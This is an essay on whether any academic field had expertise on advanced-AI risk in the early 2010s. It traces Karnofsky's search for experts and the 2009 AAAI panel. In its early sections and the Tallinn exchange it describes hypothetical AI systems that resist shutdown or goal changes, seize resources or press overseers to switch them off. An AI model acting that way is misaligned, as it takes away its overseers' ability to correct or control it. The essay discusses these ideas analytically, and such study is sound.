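# Whether any academic field has expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and why none did in the early 2010s

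## The question and what would count as expertise on it

Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that no mainstream academic or other field is "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. At the time, he led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that had begun to fund work on those risks. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or that would change society about as much as such AI would. The risks in question are global catastrophes, up to human extinction.

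Whether any academic field has expertise on the risks of advanced AI matters because most people who must act on those risks cannot assess them personally. A minister who wants to know whether a pesticide is safe can find toxicologists to ask without knowing any toxicology. Toxicology is an academic field, a community with its own training, journals, posts and standards for judging work, and its members have already identified who among them is competent. A minister, funder or ordinary reader who wants to know how dangerous advanced AI is must decide whom to ask before learning anything about the subject. Much of the question concerns governments, markets and the value of future lives, which a computer science degree does not cover, so even the people who build AI systems, the obvious choice, are trained in only part of it.

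### The early argument for concern

Around 2010 the case that needed judging came from a small number of writers. Its oldest part, the conjecture of an intelligence explosion, comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage in full, including Good's conclusion that people would need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Yet the abstract of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First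 Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's reasoning about what a machine could do leaves open what it would do, a question the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro took up. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture from March 2008, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. If the robot improves its own algorithms, it will play better chess from then on, so it has reason to modify itself. If someone changes its goal, it will stop pursuing chess, so it has reason to protect the goal. It can't play once it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent that too. Computing time,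 energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it also has reason to acquire them, regardless of who owns them.

Omohundro drew the general form of this argument from microeconomics. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that nobody can exploit must behave as if it gives every outcome *s* a value *u(s)* and chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value, Σ *p(s|a)·u(s)*. Omohundro's example of an exploitable agent is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so will spend money going round in circles. Competitors exploit only the inconsistencies they notice, but a system that can inspect its own code could look for all of them, and would tend to become an increasingly consistent maximiser.

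Critics have most reason to question this step, because the theorem places no limit on what the function *u* is about. A system that valued following its instructions today, and gave no weight to the state of the world next year, could satisfy the theorem and never hoard anything. Burden and colleagues add that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise any utility function, so high intelligence does not seem to require it. Omohundro also allowed for some exceptions, such as a system that deters attackers by giving itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so would harm its other goals.

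Eliezer Yudkowsky considered capability and aims together. His work was the centre of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he warns against inferring what an AI system will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but we can't conclude that it will until someone shows that it would have that aim. The same step is missing from "AI could wipe out humanity, so it will" and "AI could cure diseases, so it will". On this view, people need a way to build a system whose aims they can vouch for. The task of giving a powerful AI system aims that match what people want was later called the value alignment problem. Yudkowsky saw two ways to fail at it. Programmers may misunderstand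 their own code and build a system that doesn't do what they intended, or they may build what they intended and find that they wanted the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky compared the speed of AI self-improvement to that of the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. If each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements, the outcome depends on whether *k* is below or above one. At *k* = 0.9994, a single improvement leads to about 1,667 in total, since the series 1 + *k* + *k*² + … sums to 1/(1 − *k*), and then the process dies out. At *k* = 1.0006, the total grows without limit. The arithmetic is sound, but in 2008 nobody could measure *k* for AI research or say whether it would stay constant. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the Singularity Institute's case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010)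 conceded that returns might diminish as a system used up the easiest improvements. They still thought rapid growth likely, partly because a glut of cheap hardware might be waiting for the first capable program. They also wrote that an AI system need not hate people to destroy them, because human survival requires scarce resources that the system may have other uses for.

### Five questions in one

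Anyone judging this argument has to answer at least five questions, each of which seems at first to belong to an existing discipline.

| Question | Discipline it seems to belong to | What lies outside that discipline |
|---|---|---|
| When will advanced AI arrive? | Computer science | Investment, chip supply, and the dating of ideas that nobody has had yet |
| What aims will it have? | Computer science and decision theory | Which aims would be good ones, a matter for moral philosophy |
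| Can people control it? | Computer security and engineering | An adversary that plans better than its keepers |
| How will firms and states behave? | Economics and political science | What the technology can do, and how soon |
| How bad would the outcome be? | Risk analysis and moral philosophy | Events without precedent or data |

The advocates of the argument divided the work in much the same way. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted theoretical computer scientists to study programs that keep their goals while rewriting themselves, neuroscientists to study the emulation of human brains, and social scientists to study the legal and social framework for such emulations. They looked to game theory, evolutionary analysis, computer security and economics for models of the risk, and to risk analysis and the study of forecasting for better institutions. Their seven-author paper came from an institute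 that described itself as too small to do the research alone.

Even a single row of the table, such as control, can require several kinds of knowledge. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and co-workers about an AI system with an off switch. If the designers give shutdown too low a value in the system's goals, the system will resist it. If they give it too high a value, the system will try to make its overseers press the switch. If they balance the values exactly, so that the system is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This is a problem in decision theory, and engineering safeguards such as locks and circuit breakers do not solve it.

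The answers also have to be combined. The chance of a catastrophe of this kind is the chance that advanced AI arrives, times the chance that it then has harmful aims, times the chance that people then cannot control it, times the chance that no firm or state prevents the worst. If a computer scientist knew for certain that advanced AI was coming, but each of the other three chances could lie anywhere between 10% and 50%, the product could still lie anywhere between 0.1% and 12.5%. And the factors depend on one another. A race between two firms shortens the time for testing, which changes the odds of losing control, so an economist and an engineer cannot work separately and multiply their numbers at the end.

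### What makes someone an expert

Psychologists who study judgment have found that skill depends heavily on the task. Before the 1990s their results seemed to conflict, with some studies showing experts performing superbly and others showing them performing poorly. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the conflict to which experts the researchers had studied. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in static domains such as physics, while decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists.

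Daniel Kahneman is known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for his work on professionals whose quick judgments succeed. When they looked for where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out two conditions for such expertise. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They also found that people's confidence in their judgments is not a reliable sign that those judgments are correct.

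Weather forecasting meets both conditions. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether the forecast was right, and gets more than 3,600 such corrections in ten years of daily work. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart et al., 1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, that forecasters largely agreed with one another, and that they did better than an operational forecasting model. The standard contrast is long-range political prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic specialists over roughly two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. The specialists knew a great deal about their countries and regions, but the events they predicted had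 few repetitions, and the feedback was late and ambiguous.

By these conditions, predictions about advanced AI look much more like the political case. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked the task of predicting when human-level AI will arrive against a list of features that favour good expert performance, including repetition, feedback, and problems that can be broken into parts. The only feature they found clearly in the experts' favour was that people expect some errors. They also collected 95 predictions that gave a date, and experts often differed by fifty years, which supports the pessimistic assessment.

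Armstrong and Sotala also reported, wrongly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each prediction was justified, and five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the mistake. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by type of author, the groups differed. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The data are very sparse and do not show which specialists are right, but they suggest that the answer a minister receives may depend a good deal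 on which specialists the minister asks.

Experts can sometimes assess a risk without direct feedback. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the yearly odds of an impact from statistics, and physicists can rule out certain laboratory disasters using a theory that experiments have confirmed in great detail. Yudkowsky made this comparison in 2006 and noted that there were no such statistics or theory for AI. He thought this made the danger more worrying. A sceptic can fairly reply that it also leaves the advocates without support for any particular estimate.

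In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with its members. A sociologist who has spent years among physicists may be able to discuss their detectors fluently but not build one. Formal qualifications are a poor guide to either kind of expertise. In one of their cases, sheep farmers in Cumbria knew things about grazing on the fells that government scientists needed after the Chernobyl accident but did not ask about. In 2010, a machine-learning researcher could contribute to machine learning, and a philosopher could learn to talk with such researchers, but there was hardly any established body of work on catastrophic risk from AI for either to contribute to.

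*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, examines how an outsider can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other when the outsider cannot follow the technical reasons of either. The outsider can still use five kinds of evidence: how well each expert handles the other's objections, how many other experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how their past claims have turned out. Goldman argues that agreement carries weight only where people have reached it at least partly on their own, since a hundred followers who would repeat whatever their teacher said add nothing to the teacher's word. Track records are often the most useful evidence because an outsider can check some of them without any training, for example by seeing whether an eclipse occurs at the hour an astronomer predicted.

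Around 2010, most evidence of expertise on the risks of advanced AI was thin. No university awarded a degree in the subject. People who dismissed the danger often made their living from AI research, and people who warned of it often worked for institutes that depended on worried donors, so both groups had a financial reason to be biased. A few early predictions of when advanced AI would arrive had already failed, and the dates given in the others had not yet passed.

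### Four questions to ask of a field

These theories address different problems, but together they supply four tests for any field that someone proposes as the place to ask:

1. Does its training cover the problem? A field may train people in one factor of the product and leave them as amateurs on the rest.
2. Do its members get feedback? This can come from outcomes, from a well-tested theory, or from smaller predictions made along the way.
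3. Do enough people study the problem to correct one another?
4. Can outsiders check who is competent, by track record or by some credential that tracks real skill?

The error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper illustrates the third test. They had published their data, but the mistake stood for about four years, until Grace looked closely at the spreadsheet while using the data for other purposes. In a field with hundreds of people working on the same question, somebody would probably have tried to reproduce so striking a result within months. As for the fourth test, reputation among colleagues is a weak substitute for results. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, and caution against studies that identify experts by nomination and then look only at how they reason.

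A field can pass some of these tests and fail others, and a field that fails may still contain people worth consulting. In 2010 there were specialists in parts of the question, such as program verification, arms races and the ethics of extinction. For a field to have expertise on the whole question, its members must be able to put the parts together, and their joint answer must have survived criticism from colleagues competent to judge it. Karnofsky denied only that any field had this broader expertise. A minister who accepts his denial can still consult a computer scientist, an economist and a philosopher, but will have to combine their answers without a profession that can judge whether the combination is sound.

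## GiveWell's search for experts, 2007 to 2016

Karnofsky assumed for several years that some field had the relevant expertise before he concluded that none did. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence about their results. The same year, they met several people who told them about Yudkowsky's argument and the Singularity Institute. GiveWell believed in working openly and published many of its notes and letters, which show in some detail how an outsider looked for experts and how he interpreted not finding any.

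### Reading the silence

Karnofsky accepted much of the argument from the start. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had thought extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, that it could transform society, and that nobody had a particular reason to assume its aims would match human ones. But he felt unqualified to judge whether the institute's ideas were important, so he looked at what better-qualified people thought of them. Hardly anyone with relevant-seeming expertise endorsed the institute, and a wide variety of people he spoke to found its views silly. He took this to mean that strong counterarguments probably existed, though he didn't know what they were.

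In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he explained part of his reluctance with Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by promising or threatening something so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he objected to investing when he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low.

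Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Karnofsky, replied that people can be unsure of an exact probability and still be confident that it exceeds some threshold. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do really well in thirty years, but he was sure the odds were better than one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably place the institute's chance of success above any threshold. People normally turn to an expert for this kind of judgment.

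In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff. He told them that his own intuitions "don't matter much" because he knew so little about AI research (Karnofsky, 2011). He relied instead on how people who should know more than he did had responded to the institute's arguments. The famous ones mostly ignored the arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them, for the same reasons he did. He suggested that the institute could earn credibility through patents, commercial products or publications, for example, but he thought its existing publications, which were in philosophy, were of questionable relevance. He reasoned that if the staff had rare insights into AI, they should be able to build a better program for speech recognition or translation. They replied that work of general use in building AI might bring on the danger they were trying to prevent.

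Karnofsky wanted achievements that an outsider could check, and the institute thought that some of those achievements would do harm. Both positions are reasonable, but together they left him with very little to judge by. He also looked for credentials mainly in technology, although parts of the argument are philosophical.

The staff offered one endorsement that interested him, from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal, found nobody, and become a donor.

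### The exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by telephone on 10 May 2011, and the two then argued by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to whatever actually happened.

In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the published record of their exchange, Tallinn explained the experts' silence by saying that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem. He added later that when they were, their awareness could often be traced to the institute itself. If Tallinn was right, Karnofsky could learn almost nothing from AI developers' silence. But Tallinn was a donor reporting on his own conversations, and Karnofsky did not yet accept the explanation.

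Most of the emails instead discuss a program Karnofsky imagined, which would take a fixed body of data, predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes by what the user wants, and report the best action. He compared it to Google Maps, which recommends a route but does not drive the car. He thought such a program would have no reason to seize resources or resist its users. Tallinn replied that it would be easy to attach a small "master" program that would repeatedly query it for the best action and carry that action out. For example, the master program could repeatedly query which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also thought that rival groups would be under pressure not to leave their systems idle while waiting for a human. Karnofsky doubted that people would do something so obviously unsafe.

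Near the end, Karnofsky remarked that their differences had more to do with philosophy and social-science intuitions than with computer science. They disagreed about how to quantify uncertainty, how to act on low probabilities, and how people would use a given kind of AI. In May he had told Tallinn that he would change his mind if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". His remark in June makes it hard to say who those people would be. It also means a lack of endorsements from computer scientists was weaker evidence than he took it to be.

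### The 2012 critique and the replies

For a long time Karnofsky had avoided debating the institute's arguments directly, because he thought others were better qualified. In May 2012 he decided that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings. Karnofsky (2012) explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

Karnofsky made three main objections. He put the chance of disaster from a "friendly" AI above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its design, because its builders would be risking the world on an untested theory. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly aims would turn out to be irrelevant, partly because more specialised AI would change the world first. Finally, he complained that the institute ignored the difference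 between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool then shows the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to work that way too, and he thought a tool would be much safer than an agent.

The rest of the critique dealt with the institute as an organisation, including a theft of $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080. In this part Karnofsky also wrote that, given the enormous implications of its claims, the institute should have been able to win more impressive endorsements if it argued well. Its best-known backers were the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and he had found no statement from either that agreed with its specific views. Clear statements from them would have shifted his view somewhat, even though neither man belonged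 to a field that had studied the problem. He was therefore prepared to count general distinction as a partial substitute for expertise.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director six months earlier, conceded in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012) that it lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them. He pointed out that the latest edition of the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, spent several pages on the risk and discussed both Yudkowsky and Omohundro. This shows that at least some prominent computer scientists had heard of the argument and thought students should know about it, though not that they endorsed it. Muehlhauser also gave three reasons why such work struggled to attract people and money, any of which could keep experts away from a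 sound argument. It concerned a more distant future than most people care to think about, it reminded them of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and very few researchers were suited to it.

Yudkowsky answered the point about tools by arguing that a program can't examine every possible plan. It has to search selectively, so the plan it finds will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. The user may also be unable to check the plan. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may have to trust its prediction of how the protein will fold.

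He then argued that if the tool was the obvious answer, it should have occurred to people who had thought about AI before. It had not been the obvious answer for John McCarthy or Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, or for I. J. Good. Kurzweil favoured merging humans with AI, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured AI that values a certain kind of complexity in what it perceives. Muehlhauser repeated the list in his own reply. The list came from an interested party, but it counts against the idea that experts were all quietly relying on the same counterargument, because people who share a decisive objection usually all give it.

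Yudkowsky concluded that the world needed full-time specialists in the safety of AI designs. Banks employ trained professionals to price interest-rate options because mistakes cost them money, and he thought that the design of a powerful AI deserved at least as much care. He proposed his own institute as the place to employ such specialists, so he had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Still, it offered another explanation for why experts had not endorsed the argument, which had troubled Karnofsky. Few such experts existed yet.

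### Which premise gave way

Karnofsky's account for Open Philanthropy describes the picture of the world behind his 2012 critique. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community has deep expertise in it, and credentials by which outsiders can recognise that expertise.
2. The risks of advanced AI, if the institute is right about them, are extremely important, so there are probably experts on them.
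3. Those experts do not endorse the institute's argument.
4. The easiest explanation is that they have strong counterarguments and are not bothering to engage.

His best guess at the missing counterargument was the distinction between tools and agents. His friends in technical fields often found it intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters had given him a good reason to reject it. The guess also made his view testable, because if the argument for concern ever became too prominent for AI researchers to ignore, they should respond with objections that included this distinction.

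Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid that discussing them would look unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 his team began a short investigation and talked to a few AI researchers. By June he was inclined to think that the field was inactive for some reason other than justified confidence that nothing needed doing.

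He changed his mind most after the reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He also found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. He had become less confident in that distinction himself, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect. In 2026 AI companies sell models that carry out long tasks on their own, so his expectation that advanced AI would mostly remain a tool now looks wrong.

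Karnofsky still believed that no recognised experts endorsed the argument, but he no longer believed that a topic of such importance would have recognised experts. He gave three reasons why this topic had none: the risks combine technical and social considerations, they do not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and they are not naturally relevant to any particular branch of computer science. In the longer account he added that nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and that he knew of no one who had clearly thought about the issues more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

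A sceptic can accept all of Karnofsky's evidence and still conclude that this topic may not be important, on the grounds that important topics attract experts and this one has attracted none. Karnofsky found it easier to doubt that important topics always attract experts, because he had believed since 2007 that advanced AI could be among the most important developments in history. Someone who doesn't share that belief needs a reason other than the absence of experts to agree with him.

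### How much silence can show

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether anyone has looked. Suppose that a person gives the argument for concern a 20% chance of being sound and then learns that no recognised expert endorses it. By Bayes's rule, the new probability is

0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*),

where *a* is the chance of hearing no endorsement if the argument is sound, and *b* is the chance of hearing none if it is unsound.

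When a competent field has examined the argument, silence would be surprising if the argument were sound and normal if it were not. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the probability that the argument is sound falls from 20% to about 3%. When nobody has examined it, silence is almost certain either way. With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.98, the probability falls only to 19.5%.

In practice, the person will not know whether a field has examined the argument. The table therefore combines the two cases, on the assumption that a field is equally likely to have examined the argument whether it is sound or unsound.

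| Chance that a competent field has examined the argument | Probability that it is sound, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 0% | 19.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Karnofsky could change his mind so much without finding any new argument for the risk. His view was near the top of the table in 2012 and near the bottom by 2015.

Karnofsky's discovery that the experts had never looked at the question removed a reason for doubt, but at best it could return a person to their original estimate. Somebody who began at 1% would still be at about 1%. By 2016 Karnofsky was calling the subject an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, and for that he had to rely on his own reading of the arguments, the weakness he saw in the criticisms, and the progress of machine learning.

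In a middle case, researchers look at an argument briefly and lose interest. A brief look is a poor test, but researchers may spot some bad arguments that way. If they then stay silent with probability 0.7 when the argument is sound and 0.95 when it is unsound, their silence lowers the probability that it is sound from 20% to about 16%. Karnofsky could hardly tell from his conversations in San Francisco whether researchers had never met the argument or had spent five minutes on it and lost interest.

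### The 2021 restatement

In 2021 Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, came back to the problem with a narrower question: when will "transformative AI" arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future? By then he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had produced a series of technical reports on the subject. He went through the questions in those reports and noted which disciplines each one drew on:

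| Question | Disciplines |
|---|---|
| How do AI models compare with human and animal brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do their abilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large system for a difficult task? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What can one estimate from only the years, researchers and money spent so far? | Philosophy, probability |
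| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| How exaggerated were past expectations of AI? | History |

No obvious job or credential covers the whole list. Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He compared it to asking companies that develop solar energy or extract oil to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. Such companies know part of the answer, but building a technology and forecasting its effects are different activities. The comparison is fair, though AI has no counterpart to the climate scientists people can consult if they distrust an oil company's forecast.

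He went beyond his 2016 claim by doubting that these questions suit an academic field at all. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, and economists study why recessions happen. Forecasting transformative AI seemed to him more like the work of the website FiveThirtyEight, which built a model to predict who would win an election, or of traders, who ask whether a price will rise. If he is right, universities could take the subject seriously and still not produce the experts that a minister would like to consult. But in a footnote he mentioned climate science as a counterexample, since it is an academic field that puts a great deal of work into forecasts. Universities can take up a practical question about the future when there is enough data, money and public demand.

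Karnofsky also stated the sceptic's case, with some sympathy. The people discussing these ideas are few, alike and insular, and what they say sounds like a story that clever people tell themselves about their place in history. A sensible person might therefore wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. He agreed that the discussion was too insular, but gave three reasons not to wait:

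- A field may take decades to form, and transformative AI might arrive first. He put the chance of its arrival by 2036 at more than 10%.
- Critics are more likely to appear if the idea becomes better known. He cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.
- A person who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on something important. He was willing to run some risk of self-delusion to avoid that.

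The appeal to urgency is the strongest of these, but it depends on a forecast from the small group whose judgment is in question. Still, even a sceptic who puts the figure at a few per cent would have a good reason to start before a consensus forms, as people do with other serious risks. Cunningham's Law is a good reason to publish the arguments and pay critics to attack them, but a weaker reason to spend large sums as if they were correct. Funders who are deluding themselves waste money if they pay for research, but may do more damage if they press for drastic policies.

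Open Philanthropy sought criticism of its reports. Machine-learning researchers reviewed its estimate of training costs, economists reviewed the report on explosive growth, and academics who study probability reviewed the estimate that used minimal information. Some reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, but Karnofsky saw no case in which a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. Each group reviewed the part it knew, and Karnofsky himself said that no field existed for judging whether the parts together supported his conclusion.

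### Objections to Karnofsky's reasoning

Karnofsky's reasoning does not help every fringe idea, but it does help any that falls outside established theory, and there are a great many of those. Physicists' silence about a perpetual-motion machine is informative even if they have never examined it, because a well-tested principle, the conservation of energy, rules the machine out. Computer science has no comparable principle that rules out powerful AI with harmful aims.

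Karnofsky's main safeguard was that he remained unwilling, he wrote, to bet on ideas he had not investigated closely. But he also meant to require less evidence before concluding that an unusual idea lacked acceptance because nobody had engaged with it. That is a risky lesson to draw from one case, especially when, as he acknowledged in 2016, the importance of AI risk was far from settled. A funder who applies this lower standard to dozens of unusual ideas will sometimes conclude that experts have neglected an idea when they have considered and rejected it.

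Another objection is that this reasoning gives authority to the people who made the argument. After Karnofsky decided that no field was competent, he turned to the people who had thought about the subject longest, most of whom already believed the argument. This would be expected even if the argument were wrong, since people who find an idea unconvincing rarely spend ten years on it. He came to see the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible, as the most likely place to find people informed about unusual topics, and Open Philanthropy began making grants to help it grow. Goldman's warning about followers who repeat their teacher applies here, and a funder who pays for a community's growth also increases the number of people who agree with the funder. The outside reviews of 2021 partly addressed this problem because the reviewers came from established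 disciplines.

Some of the evidence that changed Karnofsky's mind also came through his social life. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was by then on Open Philanthropy's staff. Karnofsky raised the matter himself in his account for Open Philanthropy and called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. He may be right, but people are poor judges of such influences on themselves. He had expected a closer look to bring him nearer to conventional opinion, and it moved him further away, which is some reassurance.

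A more serious weakness is that much of his evidence about AI researchers was second-hand. It was largely friends' impressions of what their colleagues in one region thought or had never thought about. He did not survey the field, and the handful of researchers his team interviewed in 2014 could not represent it. More direct evidence was available, since a panel of leading AI researchers had met in 2009 to discuss such fears.

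## Computer science: the AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society of AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel's charge, which is still on AAAI's website, mentions Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that superhuman AI was inevitable. The panel was to respond to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines. It came closer than any other episode around 2010 to an academic field answering the minister's question in its own name.

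The panel had 25 members, nearly all of them AI researchers. Tom Mitchell had written a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun had led the team behind Stanley, a robot car that won a desert race in 2005. A few members did work that overlapped with other disciplines. Margaret Boden was a philosopher and cognitive scientist, Edwina Rissland studied AI and law, and David Parkes and Michael Wellman combined computer science with economics. No member was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk, technological forecasting or international politics.

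The members split into three subgroups. David McAllester led one on the pace of AI progress, public concerns and control, and David Waltz led one on ethical and legal questions. The third, under Milind Tambe, was to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances, according to AAAI's website. The panel's published findings instead list it as a group on shorter-term challenges, and they give no dates for anything. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Six of them presented highlights at a conference in Pasadena that July (IJCAI 2009), and the chairs published an interim report in August.

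### What the panel concluded

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on shorter-term problems. Its members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms. The chairs expected such technical work to improve understanding of how likely an explosion was and how dangerous it would be.

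These recommendations are somewhat at odds. It is reasonable to think an event unlikely and still want a better estimate, but if nobody had yet defined the event properly, the panel had a weak basis for reassuring the public about it.

The interim report contains very little evidence for "low likelihood". It has no probabilities, no count of how many members held each view, and no reply to the reasoning of Good or Omohundro. The chairs mention a rationale for scientists' comfort but do not state it. They come closest when they remark that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI scientists found somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect advanced AI to arrive late, but it is not evidence about what aims such a system would have or whether people could control it.

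The panel apparently never published a final report, which might have filled the gap. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim report in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, still with the statement that the final one "has not yet been issued", and AAAI's website links only to the chairs' report and a set of slides. In a reply in the same book, the AI researcher Itamar Arel suggested that the report reflected his field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the not so distant future, named deep learning as a promising approach, and warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios could prove a historic mistake.

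The word "overall" also covered some disagreement. McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control, was much more worried than the summary of its work suggests. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a collection of public statements, quotes his view that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and that the result would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". According to an acquaintance, he also said that the singularity could come within a couple of decades.

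Karnofsky's conversations in San Francisco had left him with the impression that AI researchers were mostly uninterested in the argument, but some of the most senior had discussed it on the panel in 2009. They discussed it briefly, as one of three topics, and published a conclusion without the reasons. This is close to the middle case in the calculation above, in which a short look by competent people slightly lowers the probability that an argument is sound.

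### Experts and "non-experts"

Horvitz and Selman call the members a "panel of experts". They attribute the worries to lay people, futurists, science-fiction writers and, in two places, "non-experts". As an example of the urgency that non-experts felt, they cite Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which was about to become a film.

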